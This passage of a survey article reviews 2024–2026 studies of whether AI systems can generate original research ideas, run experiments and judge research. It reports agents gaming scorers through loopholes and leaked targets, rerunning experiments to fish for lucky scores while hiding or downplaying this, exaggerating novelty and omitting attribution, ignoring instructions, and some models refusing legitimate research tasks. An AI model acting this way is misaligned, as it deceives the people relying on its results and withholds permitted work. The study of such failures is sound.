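New concepts are much harder to measure. Experts can judge whether the core of a solution goes beyond established approaches, but the better test is whether other people find the concept useful, which can take years to learn. Tests of whether a system can come up with new questions are even rarer, because experimenters usually give it a question to work on. They learn how well it answers, but not whether it would have thought of a question worth asking.

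### Ideas that looked better than they were

Three studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University began with expert ratings and ended with automatic experiments.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared human and AI research ideas, with the help of 104 researchers who work on language technology. Forty-nine of them each wrote an idea, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them; 24 did both. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as coding, mathematics and social bias. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote the human and AI proposals in the same style, so that reviewers could not recognise the source from the writing.

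The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference is real but modest, at a little under half a standard deviation, and many human ideas scored above many AI ones. When a researcher chose among the AI ideas by hand, their average novelty score rose to 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that could easily be chance.

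The agent had an advantage because it submitted the ideas it ranked highest from thousands of attempts. The people spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals, and 37 of the 49 thought of the idea on the spot. On average, they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary. The reviewers also barely agreed with each other. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

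The agent also repeated itself. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas were distinct, and it produced fewer new ones the longer it went on. This repetition greatly reduces the benefit of generating many ideas. If each distinct idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one a researcher needs, 4,000 distinct ideas give a 98% chance of success, but 200 give only 18%.

### What happened when people tried the ideas

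The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the novel-looking ideas were any good. It randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, 19 of whom got a human idea and 24 an AI one. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the project and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI.

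| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' early advantage. The human ideas finished slightly ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish whether people's ideas were better.

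Most of the loss occurred because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Reviewers of finished projects also notice missing comparisons and high costs. Some AI proposals were impractical, which explains a smaller part of the loss. Six of them called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic ratings instead to save money and time. Leaving out those six projects did not change the result.

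The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the method in the finished project was the same as in the proposal. Perhaps the full paper showed more clearly how much the method drew on earlier work. Or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of the whole project. If so, a novelty score partly measures how much a reviewer hopes the idea will work, and the AI ideas' lead in 2024 is weaker evidence of originality than it seemed.

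Both studies used a model from June 2024 and covered only prompting, so as measures of what AI can do, they are now mainly of historical interest. They are still a good reason to distrust any claim about AI ideas based only on proposals.

### Letting results guide the next idea

People needed about 100 hours to test each idea in 2025. Si, Yang and colleagues automated this step in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). A language model proposes a batch of ideas in plain English, and the same or another model writes the code for each. A scheduler then finds free processors and runs the experiments. In the next round, the prompt includes earlier ideas and their scores. At first, half of the new ideas are variations on those that beat the starting method, and half are meant to be completely different. The share of variations grows in later rounds.

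They tried this on two problems. One was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The other was to improve a common method of training models on mathematics, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above average.

| | Starting method | Best method from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
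| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human results came from very different competitions. The 68.8% was the best student result on an assignment in a Stanford course, while the 2.1 minutes was the record on a public leaderboard in December 2025. The search did about as well as the best student but was far from the leaderboard record.

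The best mathematics result also involved little invention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the training method worked better here without two of its usual corrections, and then tuned the settings precisely. On the language-model problem, the best result from Claude Opus 4.5 combined several changes to the network's design with tuning and with averaging successive versions of the model.

Some of the other ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the models had no search tool. One of these ideas was to reward a model for giving varied answers to the same problem. The resemblance suggests that models can reach ideas that researchers consider worth publishing, but it is not evidence that models can go further, since researchers had reached the same ideas.

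More rounds helped only Claude Opus 4.5, which kept improving on both problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 tended to stop early.

Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to have better ideas by rewarding it for good results. Its ideas improved on average, but the best one did not. On the language-model problem, the number of ideas that were versions of the same two simple changes rose from 51 of every 128 at the start of training to 119 by the end.

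This happened because ordinary training improves the average result, while discovery depends on the best one. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, and a bold one scores 0.9 one time in fifty and zero otherwise. The bold idea averages only 0.018, so training will discourage it. Yet a batch of 128 bold ideas has a 92% chance of containing at least one that scores 0.9. A laboratory that trained its agents this way could make them more reliable but less likely to find something important.

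The study did not measure novelty or test larger models. It shows that results can help a system improve its ideas, but not that they make the ideas more original.

### Do agents invent methods?

Two larger studies in 2026 looked directly for new methods. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading models 36 tasks, including training models, speeding up software and solving algorithmic puzzles. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor solution, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and a scorer. The researchers examined the best of each model's three attempts at each task, 252 solutions in all.

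Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories by comparing the final code with the original and reading the agent's notes. The largest category, with 111 solutions, combined known techniques. The researchers checked by hand every solution the model labelled as a novel approach and kept the label for only three.

Even these three combined familiar components in a way that suited the task. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how each part of the picture was moving, shifted the previous frame accordingly and corrected the errors. Engineers have long used such motion estimates, but they did not follow from the standard approaches to that task. So the study found a few original combinations but no new technical components.

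By contrast, 16 solutions exploited a loophole in the scoring. When an agent did something unusual, it was five times as likely to have found a loophole as a new method.

The count of three may be too low, because people did not recheck solutions that Claude Opus 4.8 placed in other categories. The tasks also gave agents little reason to be original. If a program is slow for well-known reasons, a sensible engineer fixes those first, and a few hours may not be enough to do more. Li and colleagues did not give people the same tasks and limits, so we can't tell whether people would have invented more.

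*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was designed so that known fixes would not be enough. It contains 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent has to improve a single component, such as an optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), and can see the code of at least three strong human methods. The agent can't edit the scorer, train for longer or submit a model above a set size. Its method also has to work in several settings, and the benchmark combines the scores from those settings with a geometric mean.

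On each measure, the weakest human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human method for a task averages 42.6, because different methods are best on different measures. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 36.0, up from 28.1 on its first attempt. It beat the human average in two of the areas, robotics and optimisation.

That performance is better than it sounds, because each agent had only 20 actions and three tests, while the human methods were the strongest that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce from years of published research. A graduate student limited to three tests would probably not beat the best published method either.

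However, more tests did not close the gap on hard problems. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had many more attempts, its scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and on a difficult deep-learning task they stayed below the best human method. In a search similar to AlphaEvolve, the program showed the agent only two of the three settings. The scores on those two held steady or improved, while the score on the hidden one fell. Web search and detailed explanations of the human methods helped only a little, so lack of information was probably not the main problem.

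Experts who read the submissions found that agents usually recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why they should work. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but often exaggerated their novelty, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning.

The weakness may be shrinking as models improve. When Lyu and colleagues told agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones, the weaker models did better, but the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The weaker models' scores also depended more on which human method their code resembled. If stronger models copy less, results from early 2026 may underestimate later systems.

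### A geometry problem

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that AI can be original. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture is about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

A grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four partners at that distance. If we shrink the grid so that points five steps apart are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has 12 partners, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight diagonal partners to the four straight ones. The model found a better arrangement than grids chosen in this way, which Erdős thought were essentially the best.

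The mathematician Daniel Litt, who checked an AI-generated proof for OpenAI, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". People had to rewrite the proof to make it clear, but a mathematician later improved its result, which suggests that others can build on the idea.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* questions how much the result shows about the new model. Another mathematician, Xiao Ma, got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. According to the essay, Ma told the model that someone had disproved the conjecture, asked for a few profound ideas and then asked it to develop one of them. OpenAI had probably also tried many of Erdős's problems before one worked, and outsiders don't know how much help its model received. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier.

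Ma's first hint may have helped a lot. Someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true has to divide their time between proving and disproving it, and Erdős's reputation may have led people to spend too much time trying to prove this one. The hint also removes the risk that the work will lead nowhere. If the older model could have the idea but needed that reassurance, the newer model's advantage was partly the research judgment to pursue an unpopular approach without knowing it would succeed.

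The Intrinsic Perspective sees this as a reason to doubt that models are progressing quickly. It could equally mean that released models can produce more original ideas than people have thought to ask for. To decide between these views, someone would have to give several generations of models the same hints and the same open problems, including some that turn out to be unsolvable.

### An unsurprising answer to an interesting question

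GPT-5.6 Sol Pro's disproof of the conjecture about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is easier to classify, because the model combined known methods. The procedure is the standard way to limit false alarms when running many statistical tests. Benjamini and Hochberg proved in 1995 that it works when the tests are independent. Experts assumed that it also works for a common kind of correlated data, but nobody had proved it.

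According to The Decoder, the model constructed a case in which the expected share of false alarms among reported findings was 0.104, above the procedure's limit of 0.1. The difference is too small to matter much in practice. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, had considered the problem the most interesting open one in his area, but Edgar Dobriban, who ran the model, found the answer "not especially surprising".

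So a problem can be important and hard without needing a new concept. The two disproofs were also well suited to AI because each conjecture was a claim about every case, which a single construction could refute. A system that can try many combinations quickly has a good chance of finding such a construction, and people can check it afterwards.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions included a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis.

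That is about one family for every 11 problems. We can't treat this as a success rate, because one problem might lead to several families, and OpenAI left out results it did not consider significant.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some extraordinary claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems. Another is a solution to the free group factor problem, which mathematicians have tried to solve since the 1940s. An advisory group of mathematicians helped OpenAI plan the release but did not endorse the results.

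Checking had only begun in October. The day after the release, OpenAI corrected 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, leaving 719. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. These results are much more reliable than the others because the checker would reject an argument with a sign error. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem.

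Lean can't show whether a result is new or important, or whether its proof contains a new concept. Mathematicians have to read the proofs to find that out, and hundreds arrived at once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether the explanations are clear enough for others to understand the reasoning and build on it. If nobody can extract the concept from a proof, the proof may have solved the problem without giving mathematicians a new way to think.

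It would also help to know how much people contributed. The advisory group had urged companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, but OpenAI did not publish the ones it used. This is a serious omission because, as Ma's experiment with the Erdős problem showed, even telling a model that a conjecture is false can make a large difference.

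### How original are these results?

A sceptic can accept that every proof is correct and still say that the model only recombines known techniques. People had posed all of the roughly 4,000 problems, often long ago. The model had learned most of the published techniques, far more than any one mathematician knows, and could try many combinations. On this view, the results show how many open problems could be solved just by connecting distant fields.

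One reply to the objection that AI systems only recombine known methods is that much of the best human mathematics does the same. A proof may combine known methods and still depend on an insight that specialists had missed for decades. Recombination alone can also plausibly explain only so much. Many experts have already tried the obvious combinations on the Unique Games Conjecture, so if the proof holds up, sceptics will need to show which known techniques it used and why combining them was not itself a deep idea.

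It is too early to tell from the October release whether AI systems can produce original ideas. The evidence that they can find valuable new combinations is strong, because the Erdős disproof impressed mathematicians who examined it. The evidence that they can produce new concepts depends on whether mathematicians start to use ideas from the manuscripts in their own work. There is almost no evidence about whether they can pose new questions, because people supplied the questions.

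### Originality without a proof checker

AI researchers have no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A correct proof passes its check however strange it looks, and it stays correct. An experiment can show that a training method works on one model with one dataset, but the method might fail on a larger model.

Experiments also require more computing time. In Si and colleagues' search, each model proposed 800 ideas for training the small language model, which had 124 million weights. Each test took up to 25 minutes on eight processors, so testing one model's ideas took up to about 2,700 processor-hours. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was already about 1,400 times larger than the small model.

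A scorer can also reward mistakes that a proof checker would reject. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models several times changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, which improved its score. The more freedom agents have to try unusual ideas, the more of their apparent discoveries will be errors of this kind, and people will have to find them.

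The problem that the missing idea would solve may also be hard to state precisely. Mathematicians could give OpenAI's model thousands of exact questions, but someone has to decide what would count as an answer to "Make a model that learns a job as a new employee does." Irie and colleagues precisely defined the problem of forgetting, but nobody has done this equally well for research judgment.

Some AI research is closer to mathematics. For example, people can prove when belief propagation gives exact answers. If the missing idea is of this kind, a model that is good at proofs could help a great deal by finding the method or by quickly showing that a proposed one can't work.

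Ma's hint has a partial equivalent in AI research too. People learn throughout their lives without forgetting most of what they knew, so an agent working on continual learning can know that some solution exists, even though nobody can tell it that a particular approach will succeed. That removes one reason for giving up. The agent still doesn't know whether the solution will work in a network like today's, or which of its own strange ideas to try with the next month of processor time.

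## Can AI systems choose, run and judge research over days?

It takes research judgment to decide which idea gets computing time and to notice when it has failed. Researchers tested this judgment in AI systems in four ways in the summer and autumn of 2026. The best model beat experts on one test, and AI fell well short of the human standard on the other three. All four results could be right, because the tests covered different parts of research, but they suggest very different estimates of how much agents could help find a missing capability.

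### Judgment measured as saved compute

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore measures judgment by how much experimental compute it saves. Its eight AI research tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist prompts designed to mislead it. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret so that no model can have seen the answers.

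The study split the work between two agents to separate judgment from programming. The model under test acted as the researcher. It described experiments in words, read the reports and decided what to do next. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. Human experts worked through the same coding agent, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

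Jaffe and Sherburn published one task that they did not use in the test. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages. The raw text includes 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, which requires repeating the Zulu text four to five times. Depending on the errors in each language, the researcher might next filter out spam and cookie notices, or repeat the Zulu less often.

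Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI training, within a limit of 120 hours overall. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task. Many of the experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became its standard. Twenty models then made six attempts at each task.

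The main measure is the compute multiplier. It compares two attempts at the lower of their final scores:

compute multiplier = expert's processor time to reach that score / model's processor time to reach it

The attempt with the lower final score counts as having used its whole budget. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert ended with after 40, its multiplier is 2. If the model ends with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another cancel out. Comparing a model directly with people works poorly when the model is far from human level, so they compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5. They then convert the results to the human scale.

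| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
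| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 thus needed less than half as much processor time as the best experts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, most of which was salary. The intervals are wide because there were only eight tasks and the models did far better on some than on others. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its multiplier.

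### Why only one of the trends speeds up

The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

Both trends come from the same attempts, so the difference must come from how the measures work, probably because scores rise quickly in the first few hours of a project and slowly after that. Suppose an expert's score is 0.2 after two hours, 0.7 after four, 0.9 after sixteen and 1.0 after forty. A model that improves its final score from 0.2 to 0.7 only doubles its multiplier, from 0.05 to 0.1. A later improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 quadruples it, from 0.1 to 0.4, because the expert needed twelve hours to make that improvement.

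The results follow this pattern. Between o1 and GPT-5.2, final scores roughly tripled and the multiplier rose fourfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, final scores rose by only 63%, but the multiplier rose eightfold.

Which trend matters depends on what limits the research. If a laboratory will get its result eventually and is waiting for processors, the hours saved matter most, and those are growing very quickly. If the search might fail, the quality of the result an agent can reach matters more, and that is improving more slowly. The evidence that it is improving at a steady pace isn't strong, however. The doubling time for final scores could be anywhere from 8 to 30 months, and the largest change in that trend also came in December 2025, though it was too small to be significant.

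Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings for everything else. The median date for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the skill of choosing problems, which TasteVal does not test, improves as fast as the skill of choosing experiments. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential kind of judgment would reject that assumption.

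### Judgment or optimisation?

TasteVal gives the researcher a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to tests of this kind in general. An agent can try one change after another and keep whatever raises the score, but they argue that it can't use this method to decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question or when to start over.

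Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this criticism. Their tasks are deliberately easy to score, and they say progress so far has come from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation. A model that labelled 540 of the AI submissions found none with a component missing from the literature, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that new methods are rare. But the experts didn't invent any components either, so the tasks seem to require little invention. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned existing ones and 8% changed the structure of a technique.

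On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working without scores.

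Both models almost always made their own test. Opus 5 often assembled one from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. So the newer model, Opus 5, was better at deciding how to measure progress, which people such as Irie and colleagues had to do themselves in the earlier searches. Its job was still much easier than theirs, because the task description specified what the system should be able to do.

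Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Two training runs with the same settings can give different scores because they start from different random numbers. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied in their first experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, so it seldom stopped testing an idea partway through.

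Newer models, however, make better use of a long project. Fable 5.1 improved its submission's score after the first 30 hours of processor time in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings.

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing that nothing will change and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. Prediction is improving far more slowly than the compute multiplier, and it is arguably closer to what people mean by research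 taste.

More thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its multiplier rose by 38%, though the interval includes zero improvement.

### Choosing between proposals

Before designing an experiment, a researcher has to decide which project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models' ability to make this judgment in *TASTE* by showing them pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, most of which answered questions that the researchers had derived from 93 real project proposals.

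The hard part was determining which proposals were better. Four experienced safety researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the two pairs' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterward, preferences that researchers felt strongly about matched 68% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

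Baig and colleagues then kept only strong preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing.

With 92 pairs, the margin of error for a model is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5's true rate could be from 50% to 70%, and the test can't reliably rank the models. The human estimate is uncertain too, because it often combines one researcher's score for one proposal with another researcher's score for the other. When the same person scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but that covers only 50 of the pairs.

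Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it, even though a proposal that does so perfectly may not be worth pursuing.

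The labels record experts' opinions of the proposals, not the results of trying them. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' opinions of AI ideas fell sharply once people had carried the ideas out, so experts' preferences between untested proposals may be a poor guide to which would succeed. A model that disagreed with the labels could have better judgment than the experts, but results close to guessing are not evidence of that.

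It may be possible to judge an agent's decisions without relying on opinions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a method that uses records of an agent attempting the same task many times. Some attempts are equivalent until the point where the agent makes different decisions. Comparing how those attempts end can show which decision was better, even if its advantage appeared only much later. The method still needs some measure of how well an attempt ended, which open-ended research usually lacks.

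### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent something as useful as a method from a recent paper. Agents running on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to find a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI processor) and no internet access.

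Their results had to compete with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which researchers published in January 2026 and which neither model had seen. The usual method, which reinforces a model's above-average attempts, gives the model only a score to learn from. If it writes a 50-line program that crashes, it learns that the program failed but not which line was to blame. Yet the computer often returns an error message that would help. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to make use of such feedback. It works like this:

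1. The model attempts a problem. Suppose it writes a program that calculates an average by dividing a total by the number of items.
2. The program crashes on an empty list, and the computer reports a division by zero.
3. The same model, now with the error message in front of it, goes back over its original attempt. It does not write a new one. At each position, it calculates how likely it would now be to write each possible next token.
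4. Training moves the model's original probabilities toward these better-informed ones.

The model thus acts as its own teacher. The quantity that training reduces, which *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) sets out, is in simplified form:

loss = KL(*P*₁ ‖ *Q*₁) + KL(*P*₂ ‖ *Q*₂) + …

*P*₁ is the model's probabilities for the first token without the feedback, and *Q*₁ is its probabilities with the feedback. Later tokens in the attempt are numbered the same way. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the model gave a 90% chance to dividing at once and 10% to checking for an empty list, and the error message changes these to 20% and 80%, the term is about 1.15. The term is zero where the message makes no difference, so the model learns most from the places where it went wrong.

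SDPO learned from fewer attempts than the usual method and took less time. The gains were larger for larger models, but a weak model may do worse with SDPO because it has to interpret the feedback to learn from it. SDPO cleverly uses known techniques, as researchers had long trained one network to imitate another's probabilities. It is a much smaller step than the transformer, so an agent that could find the missing capability on its own should be able to find an advance of this size.

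Neither agent matched SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying earlier methods, but its technique also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless claimed success. After failing to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported good results that came from luck. If a useless technique's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The agents' notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6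 Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both agents also described each technique in detail but barely acknowledged earlier work. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion, but either way a person has to check every result.

Fable 5 may be a poor choice for judging what AI can do in research. Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn left it out of TasteVal because it refused so many of their tasks. Those restrictions could partly explain Fable 5's failure.

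By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to come up with the idea, but they still didn't match the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model, using a partial version of SDPO that it presented without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the original result.

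This weakens the case for a division of labour in which people supply the ideas and agents do the rest. Two of these models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, have estimated multipliers above 1 on TasteVal, yet they couldn't fully carry out an idea that someone else had already shown to work. Fable 5.1 also gave up on an idea that was right. Any search risks this mistake, because a few failed experiments can mean either that an idea is wrong or that the first version of it has a fault.

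InnovationEval has used only one paper so far. SDPO was also a success, and many researchers who spent 3,000 GPU-hours looking for a new technique would find nothing as good, so the agents' failure to match it does not show that they are worse than an ordinary researcher. Owen and Bye add that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues based the six-day test, which gave the agents no score to improve, on two unpublished papers. They call their method a shadow evaluation because an agent works on the same question as a research team without seeing the team's paper. Both teams had submitted their papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when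 new data differ too much from the old for reliable predictions.

The teams wrote down their questions without hinting at promising approaches. An agent running on Opus 4.8 then had five days, later extended to six, to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had $3,000 to spend on model use, processors for experiments, and full access to the web. One of each original paper's authors graded the result on the conference's scale, where 1 is a strong reject and 6 is a strong accept. The paper on personas got a 2, and the paper on tables got a 1.

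Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' records and found five recurring failures. One was poor judgment about what makes a result worth publishing. The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. In the project on tables, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

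The agents also responded to criticism without creativity. They could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later pointed out. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than designing a better experiment or finding another way to ask the question. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper.

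The agents also did not start over when an approach failed. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but kept its negative conclusion. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

Poor awareness of resources made this worse. Both agents could check their balance at any time, but they finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

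Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. They acknowledged the rules on how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers were longer than the conference allows, so the organisers would have rejected them without review.

The agents did all the engineering, however, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing software faults on rented machines. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also found the agents' opening hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. The agents' main weakness was therefore what they did after their first ideas failed.

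To check whether the model or its software caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The new agent did clearly better at finding a realistic dataset, but it still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also had the opposite problem with resources, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

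Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches, which they might have preferred. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have led them to write up a negative result instead of reporting that they had found nothing. A software fault also made the agents restart and lose part of their working memory, 14 times in one project and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, since both projects failed in similar ways.

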